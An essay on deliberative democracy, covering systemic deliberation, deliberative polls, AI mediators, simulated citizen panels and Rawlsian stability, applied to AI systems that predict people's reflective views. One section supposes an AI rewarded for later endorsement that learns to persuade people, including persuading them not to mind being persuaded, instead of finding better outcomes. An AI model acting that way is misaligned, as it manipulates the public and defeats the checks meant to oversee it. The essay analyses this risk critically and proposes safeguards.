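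Hammond goes too far when she concludes that such a culture would do better without any deliberation modeled on the ideal speech situation. A political culture is hard to observe, and she does not explain how to tell whether a society has enough of it. Criticism also has to lead to decisions somewhere. Tenants can expose an unfair eviction law by protesting, but someone still has to write a better one, and Estlund's strict rules for legislatures seem about right for that job.

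## Deliberation spread across a whole society

In *A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy*, Mansbridge, Thompson and colleagues (2012) proposed judging the whole deliberative system, meaning all the connected places in a society where people exchange political reasons. These include legislatures, courts and government agencies, as well as the media, advocacy groups, schools and everyday conversation. They proposed this because protests and legislatures do different jobs. A theorist who compared each with an ideal discussion would rate the protest poorly and overlook how much the legislature might learn from it. Mansbridge and colleagues also argued that no single forum, however well designed, could make most of a democracy's decisions legitimate.

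### Three functions and a division of labor

On their account, a deliberative system's epistemic function is to base opinions and decisions on good information and relevant reasons. Its ethical function is to promote mutual respect among citizens, and its democratic function is to include many different voices and interests.

No single part of the system has to do all of this. Suppose a city council is considering a waste incinerator. Engineers can estimate the emissions, a newspaper can tell residents about the plan, neighbors can argue about it in a café, and the council can weigh the objections and vote. Together they may deliberate accurately and inclusively, even though the engineers do little to include residents and the café arguments add little accuracy.

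A part of the system can help even while breaking the rules of good discussion. Suppose residents near the site block the road and shout down the engineers. They are disrespectful and exaggerate the danger, but they also make the council notice that the trucks will pass a primary school. Mansbridge and colleagues thought that disruptive protests, whether by the radical left or the conservative Tea Party, might improve the system if they voiced a minority opinion that others had long ignored. They would weigh this benefit against any tendency of the protests to frighten other people out of speaking. In a short essay, Levine finds a similar idea in Habermas, who valued movements such as squatters and tax protesters because their conflicts improve discussion as a by-product, by forcing the public to debate what the state and the market should do.

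Estlund also allows some incivility, but he asks whether it offsets an unfair advantage. The systemic test is whether it makes the whole society deliberate better, and incivility by people who already have plenty of power could pass that test.

### Owen and Smith's objection

Mansbridge and colleagues recognized that almost any behavior might turn out to be useful to a deliberative system. The political theorist John Dryzek argued, for example, that the rhetoric of the Australian populist Pauline Hanson, including its racial stereotypes, made Australia more deliberative. It made explicit the views that people had taken for granted or pushed aside, he argued, so others could respond to them. In *Deliberation, Democracy and the Systemic Turn*, Owen and Smith reply that defending her rhetoric this way uses the people she insulted as a means to a better debate.

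Their main objection is that a system could pass the test with hardly any citizens deliberating. In Robert Goodin's model, the party caucus, the election campaign, the parliamentary debate and the bargaining after the election each supply some of the virtues of deliberation. Politicians do all the deliberating, and citizens only vote. If the point of deliberation is just to make decisions respond to the relevant reasons, this arrangement is as legitimate as any other whose decisions respond to them equally well.

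Owen and Smith think this leaves out two things. First, people who reason together can come up with reasons none of them had before, so an arrangement without such discussion may not respond to the same reasons at all. Second, citizens need to be able to see themselves as equals who make their rules together.

A system-wide score can also hide inequality. Suppose two towns have 100 citizens each. In the first, every citizen spends an hour a month in serious political discussion. In the second, ten citizens spend 12 hours each and the other 90 spend none. A score based on total hours would rank the second town higher, 120 to 100. Owen and Smith compare this problem to Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons.

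Owen and Smith would instead ask how able and inclined citizens are to take a "deliberative stance", in which people treat one another as equals and exchange reasons as if they had to reach a decision together. They would also ask how evenly this ability is spread. Dennis Thompson pointed out that a society could be full of such conversations while its government ignored them, and Owen and Smith accept that the conversations must connect to actual decisions.

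The objection is strong against Goodin's model but weaker against Mansbridge and colleagues, who wanted to judge the parts as well as the whole. They said little, however, about what to do when the two judgments conflict. Owen and Smith suggest that each part should meet a minimum standard of respect, except where people face serious inequality. That exception would excuse the residents who blocked the road if the council had always ignored them, but it would not excuse Hanson.

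### What discussion does to real opinions

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. That standard is idealized, but people carry it out themselves, under conditions only somewhat better than usual. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford has run more than 150 of these polls.

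In 2019, organizers brought 523 registered voters together for a long weekend, called America in One Room, to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. Stanford News (2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans began extremely far apart on 26 of the 49 proposals. By the end they had moved closer on 22 of the 26, significantly on 19. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) also found large decreases in hostility between supporters of the two parties.

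Participants remained more active in civic life over the long term, but according to PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, they eventually returned to their old views. This makes it hard to say what they "would think" on reflection. The opinions they held on Sunday evening followed better discussion, but their later opinions had been tested in everyday life. An AI that predicted both correctly would still need a reason to act on one rather than the other.

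A deliberative poll gives people new information and new company at the same time, so it cannot show which of the two changes their minds. Goodin and Simon Niemeyer tried to separate these effects in a 2003 study of an Australian citizens' jury. Its 12 members considered the future of a controversial road through a rainforest, and their views were measured at the start, after the evidence and again after the group discussion. Most of the change came before the discussion, which suggests that much of deliberation happens inside people's heads. But the jury was very small, and its members were already in one another's company when they heard the evidence.

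The much larger 2017 Korean poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors shows a similar pattern. According to Jang and colleagues, among panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57.0% to 59.3% after the information stage, then barely changed, at 59.2%, through a three-day deliberation session. These are net figures, so many people could have changed their minds in opposite directions.

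Discussion may also improve people's reasoning without changing the totals. In 2023 Niemeyer and colleagues introduced an index that compares how far participants agree about the relevant considerations with how far they agree about policies. If two jurors have the same concerns about a rainforest but want opposite things done with the road, at least one has probably not connected reasons to conclusions. The index rose in the great majority of the 19 forums they studied. Time spent building the group and its norms of discussion helped most, especially when the issue was complicated. A group can score well on this index and still be wrong, since people can reason consistently from the same mistake. But the result suggests that deliberating together affects how people use information, which the jury study could lead one to doubt.

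### AI as a mediator

The Habermas Machine uses a small prediction as one step in a real deliberation. Participants work in groups of up to five and write short opinions, but never talk to one another directly. The system predicts how each member would rank the draft statements and uses those predictions to hold a simulated election. The group then criticizes the winning statement. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

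A later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that groups were less divided afterward. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority opinions somewhat more weight. The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. For a thousand residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 tables of ten, with the system finding common ground within each table, then among groups of tables, then among all of them. Nobody has shown that this works. Tessler and colleagues also warn that people might misstate their opinions to pull the result their way, and that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English.

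Meeting in person can also build mutual respect. After America in One Room, one of its organizers said that people "began to see one another as human beings". A mediator that passes written statements between strangers probably builds less respect, even if it finds more agreement. This is a good reason for Tessler and colleagues to treat the mediator's statements as proposals for people to discuss rather than as decisions.

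Other researchers have put language models into live conversations, with mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring task. Each member knew different things about the candidates, so a group could identify the best one only by pooling its information. In two thirds of the groups, a language model without access to the right answer summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. Of the 46 groups without this help, 15 chose correctly. When the model wrote to members privately, 26 of 46 groups did, and the same number did when it addressed the whole group.

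An earlier experiment, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay 2025), was less encouraging. It had 281 groups choose a city for a sporting event, another task that required them to pool information. A facilitator running on an older model, GPT-4o, got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly improved the decisions. The later experiment may have had better results because of its newer model or better-timed messages, or because its task was different.

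Many political questions have no agreed correct answer, which makes a facilitator's influence harder to judge. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money among charities. Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted support toward or away from particular charities, and participants preferred having the facilitator. People's satisfaction with a process is therefore poor evidence that it has not steered them.

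Real deliberation can also serve as a standard for AI. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six language models for about ten minutes. Three quarters discussed proposals from a set of 65 used in four earlier deliberative polls, and a control group talked about travel. Across the proposals, the chats tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had, while the control group showed no such pattern. But the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, and the chats left it almost unchanged, perhaps because nobody in them had to face an opponent. Hewitt and colleagues treat deliberative polls as a benchmark but advise against using them as a training target, since a model could produce the same changes of opinion by quite different means.

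### Simulated panels and a real one

If a simulation could reproduce a deliberative poll, there would be some reason to trust it where no poll had taken place. Jang and colleagues based simulated citizens on respondents to the Korean reactor poll, so the two can be compared directly. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated. The table gives the share in favor of finishing the reactors, among those who took a side, for the real panel and for six language models.

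| Stage | Real panel | Six models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The real panel favored finishing the reactors, but all six simulated panels ended up opposing it. A government that had relied on any of them would have got the public's considered opinion backward. All six models gave the real poll's correct result when asked directly, but their simulated citizens still did not reach it.

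The simulated citizens also responded oddly to one another. When Jang and colleagues told them that an argument against their position came from their own earlier contribution, between 81% and 93% changed sides. In every model, fewer changed sides when the same argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source.

Each simulated citizen was based on only a few facts, such as age, occupation and party, and an initial opinion used to match the panel. Fuller profiles may not solve the problem, judging by evidence from *Habermolt*, the platform where AI representatives deliberate for their users. Opinions that representatives wrote from stored notes about their users had an average similarity of 0.745, where identical texts would score 1, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes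 began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison with interviews is rough because only 33 of the opinions came from them, but the models seem to give their own usual answer when they lack information about a person.

Errors by representatives matter more for the system than for any one user. If one representative gets its person slightly wrong, the others can make up for it, but when thousands lean toward the same answer, the society loses some of the disagreement that deliberation is supposed to work on, and the result looks like consensus.

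### Computed reflection as one part among others

Applying the deliberative systems approach to computed reflection is an inference, since its theorists were not writing about computed reflection. The most natural role for computed reflection in such a system is epistemic. Suppose the city council asks an AI what residents would think of the incinerator after proper reflection, and the AI predicts that most people near the school would accept it if the trucks took another road. Even if the prediction is unreliable, it is useful, because residents can say whether it is true of them and engineers can check the other road. Jang and colleagues would use simulated debates in the same way.

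The ethical function is harder to serve with a prediction. Mansbridge and colleagues say that deliberating with someone means understanding that person as "a self-authoring source of reasons and claims". The AI could help neighbors do this by explaining each side's concerns to the other. But if it only computes where their argument would end, they have no occasion to listen to one another and will be no better at it in the next dispute.

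The AI's advantage for the democratic function is that it could take account of night-shift workers, carers and others who never come to meetings. But Stone argues that inclusion is not the only democratic value at stake. He suggests that critics of citizens' assemblies are implicitly appealing to popular sovereignty, the idea that the people should rule. An AI that gave everyone's reflective views equal weight would include everyone without the people ruling. This problem is clearer in Mark Warren's rival list of functions, which Dean (2019) sets beside that of Mansbridge and colleagues, because one item is "empowered inclusion".

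If computed reflection replaced the other parts, it would be the extreme case of what Owen and Smith fear. Its decisions might respond to every relevant reason even if no citizen had deliberated about anything. The reasoning behind Goodin's model implies that nothing would be wrong with this. Anyone who objects therefore needs more than a systemic view, such as Owen and Smith's claim that it matters whether citizens themselves reason together as equals.

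Another objection does not depend on that claim. Owen and Smith point out that a society's institutions and practices help to produce its perspectives. The residents, for example, came to care about the trucks because of the protest. If parties, unions, newspapers and movements declined because they no longer affected decisions, the AI would have to extrapolate from the attitudes of people who had heard fewer arguments and met fewer opponents. It might supply the missing ideas itself, but it would then be less clear whose reflection it was computing. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Oleart and Palomo Hernández's related criticism that AI mediation encourages "disintermediation", the bypassing of organizations that stand between citizens and government.

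An AI could have this effect without any formal power. Suppose the council begins by treating the AI's reports as advice. Over five years it follows all 40 of them, and attendance at its public hearings falls from 300 people to 30. Residents have learned that speaking at the hearings makes no difference, even though nobody decided to replace them. The council could catch this early by recording how often a hearing leads it to depart from a report, and by treating a long period without any such departures as a warning, even if every report was good.

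The timing of the report might help as well. Goodin thinks a system works only if its parts act in the right order, and a report that appears before anyone has spoken could easily set the terms of the debate. The council could hold one hearing before publishing the report and another afterwards, at which residents question it. People could use AI in the same way during the long reflection, since they would still do the reflecting themselves and could treat each prediction as one more argument to consider.

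Owen and Smith would go further and give some power over whether to adopt a new arrangement, such as a qualified veto, to the people it would leave with a smaller role in deliberation than others. Under that rule, the residents near the incinerator could insist on a hearing even if the AI had correctly predicted everything they would say.

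## Whether people could accept the result for their own reasons

The residents near the incinerator might agree to a new arrangement and regret it ten years later. Rawls thought that a conception of justice should win agreement at the start and also be stable. He called a conception stable if people who grow up under it come to want to uphold it, strongly enough to resist the usual temptations to break its rules.

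### Rawls's two accounts of stability

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls turns to stability only after the parties in the original position have chosen their principles. He needs this order because people's attitudes depend partly on their institutions, so nobody can say how envious or resentful citizens would be without knowing which principles they grew up under.

Rawls then describes how citizens would acquire a sense of justice. Children come to love parents who plainly love them. Later they come to trust people who do their share in teams, jobs and other joint activities. Eventually they become attached to the principles behind institutions that have benefited them and the people they care about. Rawls expected citizens to become attached to his own principles because these never require anyone to accept a worse life merely so that others can gain more. A utilitarian society might require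 this, and its citizens would need unusual sympathy for one another to support it.

Citizens also have to find that being just is good for them. Rawls's original argument for this relied partly on Kant's idea that people express their nature as free and rational beings by acting justly. He later decided it was unrealistic to expect everyone to believe this. Free people go on disagreeing about religion and morality because the evidence is complicated, the concepts are vague and they have lived different lives. A devout Catholic and a utilitarian might both reject Kant's idea. So the free institutions Rawls recommended would produce disagreement that his account of stability had left out.

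In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls therefore limited his theory to basic political questions and stopped relying on any one view of how to live. Citizens could support the same political principles for different reasons, drawn from their own religion or philosophy. A Catholic might support religious freedom because God wants people to believe freely, and a utilitarian because persecution makes people miserable. Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. When citizens uphold an arrangement because of convictions like these, he calls it stable for the right reasons.

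Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while the balance of power does. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought rulers should suppress heresy, and they tolerated each other only where neither could win. In his 1987 article *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls says such an arrangement depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies".

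Suppose toleration is worth 50 to each side, victory is worth 100, defeat is worth nothing, and fighting costs 30. A side with probability p of winning will fight if

100p − 30 > 50

which means that p must be above 80%. Two evenly matched sides will keep the peace, but one of them may attack if it grows much stronger. A group that believes in toleration would not count suppressing its neighbors as a gain, so a change in its strength would not tempt it to fight.

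*Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu 2021) questions Rawls's claim that a democratic truce is inherently unstable. Rawls thought self-interest alone could not lead people to restrain themselves or cooperate. This does seem too pessimistic, since people who expect to deal with one another for decades have selfish reasons for restraint. But those reasons disappear once one side no longer needs the other, and the owners of a very powerful AI might be in that position.

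### A test in four steps

Rawls was writing about the institutions of a democracy, so applying his ideas to computed reflection is an inference. They suggest a test with four steps:

1. State the outcome.
2. Ask whether people living under it would come to support it.
3. Ask whether people with different moral and religious views could each endorse it.
4. Check that the support does not come from force, dependence or manipulation.

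Suppose an AI reports that after ideal reflection humanity would forbid keeping farm animals in conditions that cause them lasting pain. The stated outcome should include only that rule. If the AI added that an animal's pain matters exactly as much as a human's, many people who could accept the rule would have to reject the outcome.

Support on the first day matters less than support after 20 years. Farmers would lose money at first, and shoppers would pay more for meat, but both might come to think the rule was right. Later support can still mislead. Sen observed that people with few opportunities may become reconciled to their deprivation, and people who have never been able to afford meat may not miss it. The opinions of people who have lived both with and without the rule would be better evidence.

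The rule has a good chance of passing the third step. A utilitarian could support it because pain is bad, a Christian because people are stewards of God's creation, a Buddhist out of compassion, and a traditional farmer because it is good husbandry. A large majority would not be enough to pass, because if 90% of a country's people shared one religion and supported a law for reasons found only in that religion, there would be no overlapping consensus.

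Like Estlund, Rawls does not let every view count. He leaves out unreasonable ones, such as those whose followers would use the state to force their religion on everyone. Designers should decide which views are unreasonable before they see the outcome, so that they cannot make it acceptable just by excluding its opponents.

The last step requires a different question for each kind of pressure. For force, the question is whether people would support the rule if nobody punished them for opposing it. Dependence is less obvious, because people who relied on an AI for food, medicine and income might praise its values for fear of losing these things, even if it never threatened them. To rule this out, they would have to be sure of keeping their supplies whatever they said. To check for manipulation, researchers could tell people exactly how they came to support the rule and see whether they still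 supported it.

### When the system can also persuade

That last check is much harder if the AI that computes the outcome also talks to the people who have to live with it. To predict whether Maria will come to support the farm rule, the AI has to know which arguments, stories and friends would change her mind, and it could use that knowledge to influence her. A forecast that 90% of people will support the rule might then be correct only because the AI had influenced them to support it.

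Suppose fair discussion would lead a share s of the population to support an outcome, and the AI can win over a share r of everyone else. Total support is then

s + r(1 − s)

If fair discussion would win 70% support for one rule and 40% for another, people's opinions clearly favor the first. Now let r be the fraction of each rule's remaining opponents whom the AI can persuade. If r is 0.8, support rises to 94% and 88%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 6. If r is 1, every outcome wins unanimous support, and the test measures only the AI's skill at persuasion.

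The AI would not have to intend any deception. If developers rewarded it for choosing outcomes that people later endorsed, it might learn that changing people's minds was easier than finding a better outcome. Telling people how the AI had persuaded them might not help, because an AI that was persuasive enough could also persuade them not to mind.

A better check would be to have the AI argue for the rule to one randomly chosen group and against it to another. If 90% of each group agreed with the side it heard, their agreement would be no evidence about the rule. If 85% supported the rule after hearing the case for it, and 60% still did after hearing the case against it, the rule would have some support that did not come from the AI. But this works only with people the AI has not already influenced, and there may be few of them once everyone relies on it for news and advice.

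Forbidding the AI to say anything would go too far, because people cannot accept an outcome for good reasons if nobody tells them the reasons. The AI could publish one argument for the rule, where opponents can answer it, instead of writing a private version for each person. A separate organization could then measure support.

### Choosing principles behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested a small part of Rawls's idea in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees for a bonus, with some fields much richer than others. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help the group. It could help the most disadvantaged members, or it could collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields.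 Some participants knew their own field when they chose, while the rest chose behind a veil of ignorance and learned their field afterward.

After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose for another round. The important cases were those in which a participant's principle had helped them in the old field but would not in the new one.

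The table compares participants behind the veil with those who knew their field. An odds ratio above 1 means those behind the veil were more likely to do what the column describes. For example, if half of those who knew their field chose to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% of those behind the veil did.

| Study | Recruited | Choosing to help the worst off | Keeping a principle that no longer paid |
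|---|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 239 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Live video game | 891 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 | No significant difference |
| Principles labeled only "A" and "B" | 235 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The veil made people more likely to keep their principle only if they had chosen to help the worst off. In the larger repeat, 66% of people who had chosen that principle behind the veil kept it when it no longer benefited them, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%.

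Many participants who knew their field presumably chose whatever benefited them most, and they changed their minds when their position changed, rather like parties to a truce. People behind the veil mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice, and those who mentioned it were more likely to keep their principle. In the first study, mentioning fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and liberal or conservative views for 2.5%. The weak connection with politics is encouraging for the third step of the test.

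However, the stakes were small. The basic task took about 11 minutes, and the second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking to a principle. The veil had no significant effect on choices when the principles had neutral labels, so the phrase "most disadvantaged" may partly explain the veil's effect. In the video game study, Weidinger and colleagues left 421 of 707 participants out of the comparison in the last column because their harvests did not match the expected ranking of the fields. The experiments show that people can stay loyal to a principle they chose for its fairness, but Rawls's test concerns loyalty over a lifetime, among people with much more to lose.

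### Surveys on reflection procedures

A series of surveys asked more directly about the results of reflection. In *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022) questioned about 1,000 Americans, who rated seven ways of arriving at a good social policy: democracy, world-class experts, maximizing happiness, maximizing consent, the views of friends and family, thinking for a long time, and debate between well-intentioned experts.

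Participants rated each method as it stands, and again in an imagined future where everyone is smarter than the smartest people today and wants to find the best solution. Average support was higher in the imagined future. It fell when participants had to assume the method would contradict their own moral beliefs, and fell further when the contradiction was about abortion. Even then, average ratings were above neutral for every method except friends and family.

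The participants seemed willing to accept a procedure that might go against them, even without expecting it to change their minds. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their moral views in the next ten years.

But Hobbhahn and Landgrebe also found that most participants expected the methods to produce views closer to their own, and that those who expected this more strongly tended to support the methods more. Believers from rival denominations might agree to let God settle their disputes, since each expects God to take their side. Such an agreement could collapse once they learned the answer. Participants were also judging whether a method makes good policy, which is different from agreeing to live under the result.

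Hobbhahn and Landgrebe ran a second survey with less favorable questions. Support fell when the decision-makers had different moral or political views from the participant. It was also much lower when the wise and well-meaning decision-makers of the imagined future were AIs instead of humans. This is a problem for computed reflection, because the AIs had the same good qualities as the humans.

For the third survey, Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn (2023) asked 1,000 Americans how a company should instruct a very capable AI acting as an assistant, government adviser or robot worker. Letting the company decide was the least popular option. Options that involved reflection generally did better than the others, and telling the AI to do whatever it believed would be best for society did well in every setting.

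*Aligned with who*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds this hard to reconcile with the distrust of AIs in the second survey. It suggests the difference may be noise, or may arise because the earlier question described a world in which AIs made all the decisions. The second explanation is plausible, since an adviser leaves the decision to someone else. The popular option's wording also helps it, because hardly anyone opposes the best outcome for society, and all participants can imagine that it is the one they already favor.

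### Fair principles instead of true ones

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that AI developers should look for fair principles rather than true ones. He doubts that any existing moral theory is the whole truth. But even if someone discovered the true theory, reasonable people would still disagree, and the discoverer probably could not convince them by evidence and reasoning alone. Building the theory into AI would therefore impose some people's values on others, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination.

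Nor is it enough, in his view, for an AI to do what people would want if they were rational and informed, because such people could still want to harm themselves or others. He considers three ways to find fair principles:

- **An overlapping consensus.** People already support human rights for different reasons. Some think life is sacred, some see rights as part of a contract with the state, and others think they reduce suffering. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid things, so they give an AI little guidance about what to aim for. Rights to food or health care would give more guidance but have less support.
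- **A veil of ignorance.** Gabriel expects that people behind it would want AI to be safe, would probably want to keep some control over it, and might want its benefits to go first to the worst off.
- **Voting and public discussion.** People would then actually have endorsed the principles, which no hypothetical choice can achieve.

These methods could give conflicting results. Under a strong version of the principle about the worst off, an AI would be aligned only if it benefited the poorest people in the world, and voters in rich countries might well reject that requirement. Gabriel suggests combining the methods but does not say which should prevail.

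Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, apply the same approach to the popular goals of making AI follow the user's intentions and making it helpful, honest and harmless. They object that both goals leave too much undecided when an AI affects several people. Suppose a landlord's AI negotiates the rent with a tenant. The goal of harmlessness does not settle how hard the AI should bargain, and the landlord's satisfaction gives the tenant no reason to accept the result. Gabriel and Keeling want AI to follow principles that come from a fair process and that its developers can justify to everyone it affects.

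Current methods probably do not meet this standard. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on a written constitution. They conclude that where reasonable people disagree, none of these gives an AI's moral verdicts enough justification or political legitimacy.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, calls its approach "recognizably Rawlsian political liberalism", partly because it tells Claude to present balanced views on disputed political questions. He also doubts how well it would carry over to other cultures, since it emphasizes privacy, autonomy and democratic institutions, while many traditions put family or community first. Anthropic admits that the framework is not fully neutral. People with very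 different beliefs might come to endorse such a document, but a company cannot create an overlapping consensus by writing down what it hopes they will accept.

### When people reject a correct result

None of this makes stability part of what is right. G. A. Cohen would say that stability matters when people choose workable rules but has no bearing on what justice is. A caste system can be stable because its lowest caste sincerely believes a religion that says they deserve their position. And a just law can be unstable because a powerful minority hates it. Rawls can accept much of this, because his parties choose their principles before anyone asks about stability. He needs to claim only that instability is a serious fault in principles people have to live by, not that every stable arrangement is just.

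Even so, people might reject a correct result. Suppose the farm rule is right, and most people still oppose it after living under it for 20 years. Their opposition would not make the rule wrong, but in practice it would be a reason to suspect that the AI had made a mistake. And as Estlund argued, being right would not give the AI authority over people.

Gabriel also warns of the opposite danger, tying AI too closely to current morality, because past societies accepted serious injustices and present ones may be doing so too. Rawls's test partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend only on people's present opinions. Many people who opposed the abolition of slavery had descendants who would be horrified if slavery returned. But nobody can observe how people would feel after living under a rule until some of them have lived under it. A few regions could volunteer to try the farm rule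 first, or legislators could pass a temporary version.

The animals are a harder problem because they would suffer if the rule failed the test, but they have no moral or religious views and so cannot take part in a consensus. A slaveholder cannot use Rawls's test to block abolition, because Rawls does not count views that deny other people their basic rights. But people disagree about whether animals have such rights, so the test cannot settle the question.

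*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a blog post, proposes protections that would apply while the moral argument continues. An AI would preserve the people and institutions that moral thinking needs to develop, give weight to many different value systems, and guarantee a minimum level of welfare to every existing being whose interests matter morally. It would not aim at any final morality. If the guarantee covered farm animals, they would not have to wait for everyone to agree. But someone would first have to decide that it covered them, and people who disagreed would have to live with a decision they had not accepted.
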